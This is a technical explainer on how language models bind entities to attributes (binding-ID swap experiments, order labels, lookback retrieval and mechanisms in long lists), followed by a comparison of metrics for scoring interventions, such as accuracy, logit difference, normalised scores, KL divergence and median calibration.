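An accuracy of zero is much more informative here than an accuracy of one half. If the attribute swap had only destroyed the link between people and countries, the model would have guessed and been right about half the time. An accuracy close to zero means that it consistently chooses the wrong capital, which requires information about which one is right. The edit also can't have worked by making "Bangkok" more likely for every question, because that would have made the answers about Alice wrong and left those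 about Bob right. The entity swap gives the same result without editing the countries, so the names carry labels too.

The most demanding check is to make both swaps at once. "Alice" and "France" then both carry the second label, and "Bob" and "Thailand" both carry the first, so each name's label again matches that of its original country. Accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. If the single swaps had lowered accuracy by damaging the activations, making both should have done at least as much damage. One difference vector comes from name tokens and the other from country tokens, so there is no obvious reason for their effects to cancel unless the model compares the labels with each other.

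The double swap's score of 0.97 would not be evidence for matching labels by itself, though, because adding random vectors to both names and countries gave 0.97 and 1.00. A high score is evidence only when each single swap has reversed the answers.

The random vectors have the same length as the difference vectors but point in arbitrary directions. Adding them does no harm, which shows that the size of the edit is not what matters. However, this control is fairly easy to pass. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, a random vector typically moves an activation along any given direction by only about 1.4% of the vector's length, so it will usually have little effect along whatever direction the model uses. A harder control would add a difference between two means that is unrelated to binding.

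Feng and Steinhardt also tested vectors other than the original labels. Using LLaMA-13b, they first subtracted Δ(1) from the name and country of the second pair, which gave both pairs the same label and reduced accuracy to chance. They then added a different weighted combination of Δ(1) and Δ(2), taken from contexts with three pairs, to each pair. When the two combinations were nearly the same, accuracy stayed close to 50%. When they were far enough apart, the model answered correctly again, even with combinations well outside the range of the original labels. Any point in this part of activation space therefore seems to work as a label, provided it isn't too close to the other pair's label.

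### Three pairs and longer chains of reasoning

With only two pairs, "not the original answer" and "the answer the hypothesis predicts" are the same thing. A third pair separates them. Feng and Steinhardt therefore moved the labels round in a circle, so that the first entity gets the second label, the second gets the third and the third gets the first. If π(*k*) is the new label of pair *k*, the edit is

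$$Z_{E_k} \to Z_{E_k} + \Delta_E(\pi(k)) - \Delta_E(k),$$

with the same formula for attributes. Moving the names and moving the countries by the same π should lead to different answers:

| Question about | Original answer | After shifting the names' labels | After shifting the countries' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (first) | capital of France | capital of Thailand | capital of Italy |
| Bob (second) | capital of Thailand | capital of Italy | capital of France |
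| Carol (third) | capital of Italy | capital of France | capital of Thailand |

Shifting the names gives Alice the second label, so she matches Thailand. If the countries shift instead, Alice keeps the first label and matches Italy, which now has that label too. Feng and Steinhardt scored the model against these predictions, averaging over shifts in both directions. Guessing would score one third. The edits had the predicted effect on most of their tasks, and worked better in larger Pythia and LLaMA models than in smaller ones. Difference vectors from one task also often worked in another.

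They also tested whether the model could use a swapped pair in further reasoning. In the one-hop task, the context says that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France and Ryan in the capital of Scotland. The question then gives a favourite colour for the person living in each of four cities, including Paris and Edinburgh, and asks which colour Elizabeth likes. To answer, the model has to infer that Elizabeth lives in Paris. LLaMA-65b scored 0.73 on questions about the first person and 0.79 on the second. The attribute swap lowered these scores to 0.25 and 0.28, the entity swap lowered them to 0.24 and 0.26, and both swaps together restored them to 0.71 and 0.77.

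A score of 0.25 may reflect as strong an effect as the near-zero scores in the capitals task, because the model was already wrong about a quarter of the time before the swap. If the model chooses between two answers and a swap reverses every choice, a score of 0.73 should become 0.27 and a score of 0.79 should become 0.21, which is close to the measured values. This interpretation depends on the scoring rule, which compares only the two answers that belong to people in the context. If it compared all four colours, guessing would score 0.25.

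The swap worked almost perfectly when each sentence linked three things, as in "Carol from Italy likes arts". Feng and Steinhardt held one of the three constant, asked about another and had the model supply the third. In all six arrangements, accuracy was at most 0.03 after a single swap and returned to at least 0.99 after a double swap. These questions are easier than the capitals task because the model only has to copy a word from the context.

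### Where the swap fails

One of the tasks replaced the countries with short biographies and asked for each person's occupation. The attribute edit failed here, as Feng and Steinhardt had expected, because a biography is about a sentence long and they edited only its first token. Copying over the activations of a different name still had the predicted effect. Since the attribute edit failed because of where it was made, the failure doesn't show whether the activations are additive. One could add a difference vector at every token of the biography, but tokens at the same position in different biographies have little in common, so the means are hard to define.

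Feng and Steinhardt found a more basic limit in a multiple-choice task. The prompt assigns a letter to each sentiment, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", before showing a film review to classify. LLaMA-30b couldn't do the task in this order, so they used tulu-13b, which had been further trained to follow instructions. They copied activations from a second prompt with the letters swapped ("A: Negative", "C: Positive"). Replacing only the activations on the last token of each sentiment word and the space after it changed the model's answers almost completely.

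If the model used binding IDs, that edit should have had no effect, because "Negative" comes first in both prompts and so has the same content and binding ID in each. Only the letter differs, so the activation at the end of the line must contain the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. There is no binding ID to exchange, so a Δ computed by averaging over letters would miss the information the model uses.

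### The label records order

The swap experiment cannot show what information the label carries, because the experimenter defined label *k* as whatever the *k*-th pairs have in common. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the label largely encodes the order of the pairs. They gave Llama2-7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes (such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M) and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the activations of the box letters. In the middle layers, these activations were arranged along one direction by the boxes' order in the list.

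Dai and colleagues then moved the first box's activation along this direction in equal steps. After one step, the model put the stone in Box Z, and after two steps it put the map there. The third step gave the map again instead of the coat, which was next on the list, and the fourth to sixth steps gave the string, the watch and the meat. They explain that the model repeated the map and skipped the coat because each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, so a fixed step can stay within one range or jump over the next.

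Like Feng and Steinhardt, they computed a mean difference, but they kept only the part that lies in this small subspace. Adding the difference between the fourth and first boxes to the first box's activation raised the fourth object's score and made the model name that object more often. The information that the swap exchanges therefore fits into a few dimensions.

An entity's place in the order can stay the same when its token location changes. If every clause starts with "I will find out that", the second box moves to a later token but is still the second box. Dai and colleagues built prompts with filler like this to distinguish order from location. The distinction also helps explain Feng and Steinhardt's position experiment. When a model processes Alice's name, it can record that she came first, then later use that record without using the token's location.

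When each entity has several attributes, a model needs to track more than the entity's place in a list. In "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", it has to distinguish two cities that belong to the same person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, looked for a record of both the entity's place and the relation's place in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Projecting the attribute activations onto the two most predictive directions produced a grid, with entities along one direction and relations along the other. Shifting an activation by the mean difference between neighbouring rows or columns lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the answer in the neighbouring cell. Disturbing the activations within this subspace reduced accuracy, while disturbing them in a random subspace had little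 or no effect. The grid suggests that the binding vector is roughly a sum of one part for the entity and one for the relation.

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) try to read statements such as "Greg works as a nurse" directly from a model's activations. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", they use the binding subspace to decide which person goes with which job.

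### Binding vectors in models trained from scratch

If content and label add up, a difference vector should work on words that were not used to estimate it. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this in small networks they trained on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". They averaged the activations at the final name over prompts that ask about the first pair, did the same for the second pair, and then subtracted one mean from the activation and added the other. They estimated the means on half of the entities and tested the edit on the other half. An edit counted as a success only if the model's top prediction became the other entity's attribute. In a transformer trained on varied data, every edit succeeded.

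The result depended on the training data. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, the edit changed 23% of answers. It changed 44% when each token appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute and the test prompts swapped these roles. The architecture mattered less, since a plain feed-forward network with no attention also reached 100%.

Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens solved a related task, continuing patterns of the form ABA or ABB, but the edit changed only about 5% of their answers. With much more training, the edit began to work. High accuracy on a binding task therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has a binding vector to swap, and a swap may fail because the model solves the task in some other way.

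### How the model gets from a name to an answer

Feng and Steinhardt state that the model retrieves the attribute whose ID matches, but they don't explain how. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the retrieval in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using questions about the beliefs of characters in stories. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes her container holds. Prakash and colleagues found a two-stage process that works like following a pointer in a computer program.

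While reading the story, the model copies the order of the character and of the container to the token that names the drink, which also stores the drink's own order. When it reaches the question, the model uses the order of the character and container to find the right drink token and retrieve that drink's order. It then uses the drink's order to fetch the drink.

The evidence for the second stage is an answer that is correct for neither prompt. In the other story of the pair, Carla comes first and her drink is tea. Copying the final token's activation from that story into the run on the original story made the model answer "beer" when the activation came from layers 34 to 52. At that depth, the activation seems to represent "the first drink" without specifying which drink, and the first drink in the original story is beer. After layer 56, the same procedure gave "tea" in all 80 test cases,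 because the model had retrieved the word by then.

In this account, unlike Feng and Steinhardt's, the attribute stores a copy of the entity's label, so the freezing in the swap experiment does more than simplify the analysis. When Prakash and colleagues exchanged the activations of the characters and containers and let the model recompute the drink tokens, the answer didn't change, because the copies at the drinks changed along with the originals. The answer reversed only when they held the drink tokens fixed. An entity swap without freezing would presumably fail in the capitals task for the same reason, since the model would copy the edited label to the country and so complete the double swap.

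Feng and Steinhardt speculated that certain attention heads compare the labels. An attention head computes how much to attend to each earlier token by comparing a query vector at the current token with the earlier token's key vector. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) applies the mean-difference method to these vectors. It averages the query and key vectors of a group of heads in Gemma-9B over 100 prompts with randomised words, adds the difference between the averages for two IDs, and measures how much attention moves from tokens with the old ID to tokens with the new one. This tests the comparison step directly, whereas a change in the final answer could have arisen at any later stage.

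### Longer lists

Almost all the evidence for clean swaps comes from contexts with two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) criticise earlier work for using so few pairs and for asking only about the last item in each group. They tested nine models with up to 20 groups and found that order is only one of three kinds of information the models use.

Their prompts assign a different answer to each kind. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They copy the last token's activation from the second prompt into the run on the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer.

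| Information in the copied activation | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| Order: "the second group" | jam |
| The word in the question: "whatever goes with Ann" | ale |
| A direct pointer to the answer: "the token *pie*" | pie |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The reflexive one exists because a transformer processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. In "Tim loves tea", the representation at "Tim" therefore can't include what Tim loves, so the model needs another way to answer a question such as "Who loves tea?"

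With 20 groups in gemma-2-2b-it, order almost entirely determined the answer in the first and last groups. In the middle groups, order accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers were items from groups close to the intended one. This fits the geometry Feng and Steinhardt found with two pairs, where the model confused labels that were close together. A list of 20 has to fit more labels into the same subspace.

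To measure how much each mechanism contributes, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula for the logit of the item in group *i*:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

The three mechanisms point to groups *i<sub>P</sub>*, *i<sub>L</sub>* and *i<sub>R</sub>*. The positional term is a bell curve whose width depends on the place in the list, and the other two terms each raise the logit of a single group. The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. A version that picks exactly one group by order alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving all groups equal probability.

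That last comparison understates how useful order is, because it puts all the probability on one group, which lowers the score whenever the model splits probability between neighbouring groups. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues kept only the positional term but let it spread out, the similarity was between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item in the group the question asked for. Removing the positional term and keeping the other two gave about 0.67. Order still carries much of the information in long lists, but it is too imprecise to identify the answer alone. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also finds both kinds of information inside attention heads, with separate subspaces for order and for the words themselves.

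The additive part of Feng and Steinhardt's account has therefore held up well. Several groups have found a component for order that they can shift by adding a vector, largely regardless of the words involved. Feng and Steinhardt also claimed that content and label are the only information in these activations that affects the answer, but this claim fails for longer lists. The failure was hard to detect with two pairs, because each pair is either first or last, and order works best in those positions.

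The mean difference could not have revealed the other mechanisms either. Averaging over hundreds of random names removes lexical information about any particular name from Δ, so after an attribute swap "France" should still carry whatever it had stored about Alice. With two pairs this made no visible difference, since the swap reversed nearly every answer. In the middle of a long list, the leftover information could preserve the original answer even if the swap had moved the order label perfectly.

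## Scoring the output: accuracy, probability, log probability and logit difference

Feng and Steinhardt scored their swaps by counting answers, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula to the logits. Both started from the same kind of output, one logit for every token in the vocabulary. A score reduces those tens of thousands of logits to one number, and different scores keep different information. In the formulas below, *r* is the right answer, *w* is a wrong answer chosen for comparison, *z* is a logit, *p* is a probability and *N* is the number of queries.

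### Counting answers

Top-1 accuracy is the share of queries on which the right answer has the highest logit:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[r_i = \arg\max_{t \in C_i} z_t^{(i)}\Big].$$

The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and *C<sub>i</sub>* is the set of tokens that compete on query *i*. Softmax never changes the order of the tokens, so ranking them by probability or log probability gives the same accuracy as ranking them by logit.

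Accuracy can be computed by comparing all tokens in the vocabulary or only a short list of candidates. Suppose the correct answer to an IOI prompt is "Mary", and the highest logits are 6 for "the", 5 for "Mary" and 2 for "John". The model is right if only the two names are compared, but wrong if all tokens are. Comparing the names tests whether the model can tell them apart, while comparing all tokens tests which word it would write. Feng and Steinhardt compare only the attributes in the context. Their median-calibrated version also subtracts each candidate's median log probability before choosing the highest.

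An experimenter can also count how often an intervention changes the model's answer, regardless of whether the old or new answer is correct. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of models that express their confidence in phrases such as "Highly likely", reports the share of trials in which the intervention changes the top token.

Interchange accuracy compares the model's answer with the one a hypothesis predicts. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm *A* and pairs one of its variables, *V*, with an activation *v* in the model *M*. For a base input *b* and a source input *s*, both the algorithm and the model process *b*, but with the value of *V* or *v* taken from a run on *s*. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines the score as the share of all input pairs on which the two outputs agree:

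$$\text{interchange accuracy} = \frac{1}{|I|^2}\sum_{b,\,s \in I} \mathbf{1}\Big[A\big(b \mid V = V(s)\big) = M\big(b \mid v = v(s)\big)\Big].$$

Here *I* is the set of inputs. Feng and Steinhardt's test with three pairs used a score of the same kind.

In a small example from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a network was right on every ordinary input, but its interchange accuracy was only 81.25%, or 13 out of every 16 interventions, so it was not computing its answers in the way the hypothesis described. One training update aimed at the interventions raised its interchange accuracy to 100%.

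A low score can also mean that the model is bad at the task. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) tested a hypothesis about the language model Alpaca on 1,000 examples that the model got wrong. Interchange accuracy dropped but stayed far above zero, and the layers and positions that scored well were largely the same as before. The paper suggests that the model was using the same mechanism and narrowly missing the right output. A count of matching answers can't distinguish a narrow miss from a wide one. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that such a count also doesn't show where the failures are, and looks for subsets of inputs within which every exchange works in both directions.

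### Measuring how far ahead an answer is

The probability of the right answer, *p<sub>r</sub>*, and its logarithm both respond to changes too small to alter the ranking. How strongly they respond depends on where the answer starts. If only the right answer's logit changes, the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial p_r}{\partial z_r} = p_r(1-p_r), \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_r}{\partial z_r} = 1 - p_r.$$

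A change in the answer's logit affects its probability most when that probability is near one half, and hardly at all when it is near 0 or 1. Log probability rises almost one for one with the logit while the answer is unlikely, then levels off as the probability approaches 1. Probability also can't fall below 0. Zhang and Nanda note that if a corrupted prompt has already reduced the right answer's probability to 0.03, no component can lower it by more than 0.03, however much that component hurts performance.

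Both scores depend on every token in the vocabulary through the denominator of softmax. A head that raises the logits of all names will raise the probability of "Mary" without helping the model choose between Mary and John. The logit difference removes this effect:

$$\text{LD} = z_r - z_w = \log p_r - \log p_w = \log\frac{p_r}{p_w}.$$

The logit difference does not show which of the two logits moved. It grows even when an intervention only makes the wrong answer less likely, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend also looking at the two answers separately. Using the right answer's logit alone is less principled, since adding 1 to every logit would change this score but not the output probabilities.

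With more than two candidates, the experimenter has to decide what to subtract. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* uses ten confidence classes and subtracts the mean logit of the nine alternatives from the logit of the original answer. This uses all the candidates, but a positive score no longer guarantees that the original answer has the highest logit. For example, if the original answer's logit is 3, one alternative's is 4 and the other eight are at 0, the score is about 2.6.

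*Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports the difference between two probabilities, which always lies between −1 and 1. The paper considers this easier to compare across prompts than a raw logit difference. The relation between them suggests some caution:

$$p_r - p_w = (p_r + p_w)\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{LD}}{2}\right).$$

A logit difference of 3.5 gives a probability difference of 0.94 if the two candidates share all the probability, and 0.47 if they share half of it. The probability difference therefore depends on both the candidates' relative probabilities and their total probability. Its main advantage is that probabilities can be added. For example, if a war began in 1732, any later year is an acceptable end date. *Beyond Patching* scores tasks like this by summing the probabilities of all acceptable completions and subtracting the sum for the unacceptable ones. Summing the logits would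 not measure how likely the model is to give an acceptable answer.

Answers longer than one token need log probabilities. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) compares a preferred response with a dispreferred one by subtracting the log probabilities of the two whole completions, each of which is a sum over tokens:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Subtracting the log probabilities of two single-token answers gives their logit difference, because the softmax denominators cancel. This no longer holds for longer answers, because after the first token that differs, the model is continuing two different texts and the denominators differ. Length also affects the result, since each extra token adds another negative term to an answer's log probability.

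### Putting the effect on a scale

Researchers often rescale a score so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean one:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{S_{\text{patched}} - S_{\text{corrupted}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

*S* can be any score, but the most common choice is the logit difference. The normalized score is below 0 when a patch makes the answer worse than in the corrupted run, and above 1 when it makes the answer better than in the clean run.

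The normalised score at which the answer flips depends on the corrupted prompt. Suppose the clean logit difference is 3.5 and the patched one is 0.3, so "Mary" is slightly ahead after patching. If the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names and leaves a difference of about 0, the normalised score is 0.09. If it makes "John" the right answer and reverses the difference to −3.5, the normalised score is 0.54. The ratio also becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close together. For example, it equals 4 when the clean score is 0.2, the corrupted score is 0.1 and the patched score is 0.5. A few such prompts can dominate an average of ratios. Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator avoids this.

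### Comparing whole distributions

KL divergence needs no candidates. It compares the probabilities *P* from one run with the probabilities *Q* from another, over the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

Zhang and Nanda use the clean run as *P* and report how much a patch reduces the KL divergence from it. The divergence is 0 only if the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. It becomes very large if *Q* gives almost no probability to a token that *P* considers likely. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) adds a small constant to the probabilities so that rounding to zero can't make the divergence infinite. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which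 averages the KL divergences of *P* and *Q* from their midpoint and cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.693).

KL divergence measures how far the output moved, but not whether it moved towards the right answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one has a probability of 0.6. An intervention that raises this to 0.8 produces a KL divergence of 0.105. One that lowers it to 0.4, which flips the answer, produces only 0.081.

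| Score | Continuous? | Linear in the logits? | Saturates? | Affected by tokens other than the candidates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy among candidates | No | No | At 0 and 1 | No |
| Top-1 accuracy over the vocabulary | No | No | At 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Interchange accuracy | No | No | At 0 and 1 | Only if they can count as answers |
| Probability | Yes | No | Near 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Log probability | Yes | Nearly, while the answer is unlikely | As the probability nears 1 | Yes |
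| Logit difference | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Normalised logit difference | Yes | Yes, if the clean and corrupted runs stay fixed | No | No |
| KL divergence | Yes | No | No, but it hardly registers very small changes | Yes |

### Why contributions add up in logits

Let *x* be the residual stream at the last position and *x<sub>c</sub>* the part of it that component *c* added (counting the embedding as a component), and let *u<sub>r</sub>* and *u<sub>w</sub>* be the unembedding vectors for the two answers. If we ignore normalisation for the moment,

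$$z_r - z_w = (u_r - u_w)\cdot x = \sum_c (u_r - u_w)\cdot x_c.$$

Each term is one component's direct contribution. *For What Reason?* (2026), which studies how models choose between "able" and "unable", calls *u<sub>r</sub>* − *u<sub>w</sub>* the logit difference direction. A component contributes to the answer to the extent that its output points in that direction.

Probabilities don't split up this way. Suppose a model is choosing between two candidate answers and, without four of its attention heads, favours the wrong one by 3 logits. Each head adds 2 to the logit difference in favour of the right answer, and we switch the heads on one at a time.

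| Heads on | Logit difference | Probability of right answer | Log probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 5% | −3.05 | Wrong |
| One | −1 | 27% | −1.31 | Wrong |
| Two | 1 | 73% | −0.31 | Right |
| Three | 3 | 95% | −0.05 | Right |
| Four | 5 | 99% | −0.01 | Right |

All four heads do the same thing, and each adds the same amount to the logit difference. The second head raises the probability by 46 percentage points, and the fourth raises it by 4. Most of the gain in log probability comes from the first head, and all of the gain in accuracy comes from the second. On these last three metrics, how much a head appears to contribute depends on its place in the order. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore regard logits as closer to what the transformer is doing, although they add that some components adjust their output to the logit difference they receive.

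Layer normalisation makes the sum only approximate. Before the unembedding, the model subtracts the mean of the stream's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, σ. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it preserves the sum, but σ depends on all the components together. Suppose the contributions to the logit difference total 6 before normalisation and σ is 2, which gives a logit difference of 3. If σ stayed fixed, removing a head that contributes 2 would lower the logit difference to 4/2 = 2. But if removing the head also shrinks σ to 1.6, the result is 4/1.6 = 2.5, a drop of 0.5 instead of the predicted 1.

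Errors of this size do occur. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) computed each attention head's direct effect in GPT-2 small twice, once with σ fixed and once with σ recomputed after subtracting the head's output. The two results differed on average by 49% of the average effect. They did not differ in a version of the model the researchers had fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation. The effects were measured on the logit of the correct next token, and a change in σ rescales that whole logit, including any part that all tokens share. The shared part cancels in a logit difference, so the error may be smaller with that metric.

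The approximation seems to rank components better than it measures them. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared the simple projection onto the logits with direct effects from patching, and the results were nearly identical except in magnitude. Wang and colleagues tried several corrections for layer normalisation on IOI and found that they were complicated and gave similar plots. The problem arises only when an experimenter tries to divide a logit difference among components. If the experimenter intervenes and lets the model finish its run, the model recomputes σ, and the measured logit difference is exact.

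### Two interventions on single prompts

Suppose again that there are only two candidates. Intervention A lowers the logit difference on one prompt from 3.5 to 0.3, and intervention B lowers it on another prompt from 0.2 to −0.1.

| Score | Intervention A | Intervention B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.5 → 0.3 | 0.2 → −0.1 |
| Share of the logit difference removed | 91% | 150% |
| Probability of the right answer | 97% → 57% | 55% → 48% |
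| Log probability of the right answer | −0.03 → −0.55 | −0.60 → −0.74 |
| Top answer | Right → right | Right → wrong |

A changes the logit difference more than ten times as much as B, but only B changes accuracy, because B's prompt started much closer to zero. If we swapped the prompts, B would lower the logit difference from 3.5 to 3.2 and leave the answer unchanged, while A would lower it from 0.2 to −3 and flip the answer.

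The share removed makes B look larger than A, because B started with so little to remove. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) criticise a score based on the fractional decrease in logit difference for this reason in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. If an intervention lowers the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls from about 0.02 to 0.01. The score is therefore a 50% decrease, although the model's answer is the same and its preference was negligible to begin with. They prefer interchange accuracy for judging whether an explanation predicts behaviour, but welcome continuous measures such as KL divergence alongside it.

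### The same shift over many prompts

Averaging over prompts turns the sudden flip into a curve. Suppose the logit difference varies from prompt to prompt with a normal distribution of mean μ and standard deviation *s*. The model is right whenever the difference is positive, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With *s* = 1, a mean of 3.5 gives an accuracy of 99.98%. If an intervention lowers the mean to 1.5 without changing the spread, accuracy falls to 93%. If it lowers the mean by another 1.5, to 0, accuracy falls to 50%. The first 2 logits cost 7 percentage points and the next 1.5 cost 43.

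Accuracy barely responds to the intervention when it is near its ceiling. Lowering the mean from 3.5 to 3.4 reduces accuracy by about a hundredth of a percentage point, and an experimenter with 1,000 prompts would probably see no change. Lowering the mean from 0.1 to 0 reduces accuracy by 4 percentage points. An experimenter who ablates ten equally important components one after another may therefore find that the early ablations appear to do nothing and the later ones greatly reduce accuracy.

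How soon accuracy starts to fall depends on the spread of the logit differences. Wang and colleagues report a mean logit difference of 3.56 and an accuracy of 99.3% for GPT-2 small on IOI. If the distribution were normal, these figures would imply a standard deviation of about 1.45. With that spread, lowering the mean to 1.5 would reduce accuracy to 85% rather than 93%.

An intervention can also change accuracy without changing the mean logit difference. If the mean stays at 1.5 while the standard deviation grows from 1 to 3, accuracy drops from 93% to 69%. A few extreme prompts can even give the mean the opposite sign from most prompts. If nine prompts have a logit difference of −0.5 and a tenth has 10, the mean is 0.55 in favour of the right answer, but accuracy is only 10%.

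### Two senses of what a model believes

The shorthand "the model believes that Alice lives in Paris" has two meanings. Categorical belief, measured by accuracy, means that the model gives answers that fit Alice living in Paris across all queries. Graded belief, measured by the logit difference, is how strongly the model favours Paris over the alternative. In the earlier example, where an edited model gave "Rome" a probability of 0.30 and "Paris" 0.28, the categorical belief is Rome, but the graded preference for Rome is a logit difference of only 0.07.

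Feng and Steinhardt's definition is categorical and covers all the queries jointly. After an attribute swap, a model that switches Alice's capital but not Bob's has not adopted the swapped context. Separate accuracies for each query only bound how often all the answers are right. After the double swap, accuracy is 0.97 for the first entity and 0.99 for the second, so both answers must be right in at least 96% of contexts.

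The size of a logit difference depends on the scale of the logits and on which answers are compared. This is a reason not to treat the graded belief as the model's real belief, even though the top answer follows from the logits. Users can change the scale by setting a temperature, a number by which the software divides all logits before softmax. Halving the temperature doubles every logit difference but leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. As for the comparison, a model can favour Paris over Bangkok by 8 logits and over Lyon by 1, so neither number alone measures the strength of its belief in Paris.

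Models can also make this kind of adjustment internally. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last feed-forward block of models including GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. These neurons have large output weights, but they write in directions that the unembedding maps to almost nothing. Their output still increases σ in the final layer normalisation, and dividing by a larger σ moves all the logits closer together. Replacing the neurons' activations with their means changed the spread of the output distribution considerably but rarely changed the top token. When Stolfo and colleagues held σ fixed during the ablation, much of the effect on the model's loss disappeared, which supports this explanation. Baroni and colleagues later found that ablating three such neurons in GPT-2 medium no longer affected the loss once they had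 removed layer normalisation.

An intervention on an entropy neuron can therefore change how strongly a model favours Paris without changing any information about where Alice lives. A fall in the logit difference alone doesn't show that the intervention removed that information.

There is no better reason to treat the categorical belief as the real one. It depends on which tokens are compared and on the rule of choosing the top token, and a tiny change in the logits can reverse it. Some software always picks the top token, so it produces the same text before and after intervention A but different text after intervention B. Other software samples from the two candidates in proportion to their probabilities, so its rate of wrong answers rises from 3% to 43% after A and from 45% to 52% after B.

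## Cases in which accuracy and logit measures disagree

### A bias towards later answers

In the capitals task, models tend to be biased towards the country that comes later in the prompt, whichever person the question is about. This bias produced the gradual trend that Feng and Steinhardt saw when they changed the countries' apparent locations. They suggest that the cause is rotary position embeddings, which systematically reduce attention to distant tokens. The first country is further from the question than the second, so it receives slightly less attention.

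A bias like this can bring accuracy down to chance even though the model is using the right pairing. Suppose the pairing of people with countries adds *s* to the logit difference in favour of the right answer, and position adds β in favour of the later answer. With two pairs, the logit differences are

$$\text{LD}_{\text{first}} = s - \beta, \qquad \text{LD}_{\text{second}} = s + \beta.$$

If β is larger than *s*, the model names the second capital both times and gets half the questions right. The average of the two logit differences is still *s*, because the bias cancels. Accuracy would suggest that the model can't do the task, while the mean logit difference would suggest that it can.

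Median-calibrated accuracy corrects for this. Feng and Steinhardt take the log probability Φ that the model gives to the *l*-th answer in context *i* when the question is about person *k*. They then subtract the median over all contexts and all questions:

$$\tilde\Phi^{(i)}_k(A_l) = \Phi^{(i)}_k(A_l) - m(A_l), \qquad m(A_l) = \operatorname{median}_{i,k}\, \Phi^{(i)}_k(A_l).$$

The calibrated choice is the answer with the highest remaining score. Here is a made-up example with one context and two questions:

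| | First answer | Second answer | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the first person | −1.5 | −1.0 | Second (wrong) |
| Question about the second person | −2.0 | −0.4 | Second (right) |
| Median | −1.75 | −0.7 | |
| First person, calibrated | 0.25 | −0.3 | First (right) |
| Second person, calibrated | −0.25 | 0.3 | Second (right) |

Raw accuracy is 50% and calibrated accuracy is 100%. The raw scores already show that the model responds to the question, since each answer scores higher when the question is about the right person. In the formula, *s* is 0.55 and β is 1.05.

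The correction uses one median for each position in the list, pooled over the countries that appear there. It therefore removes a preference for the second answer, but not a preference for Paris over Bangkok. Removing that preference would require a separate median for each country.

### Where the correction comes from

Feng and Steinhardt credit the method to *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), which studied how GPT-3 performs tasks after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. In one task, the prompt contained four film reviews labelled positive or negative, and the model had to label a fifth. Changing only the order of the four examples could move the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4%. When three positive examples came first and a negative one came last, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

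Zhao and colleagues found that such biases typically shift all the model's scores in one direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a high probability of "Positive", so the usual threshold of 0.5 produced frequent errors. The probabilities still separated positive from negative reviews well, and moving the threshold to 0.68 raised accuracy to 94%.

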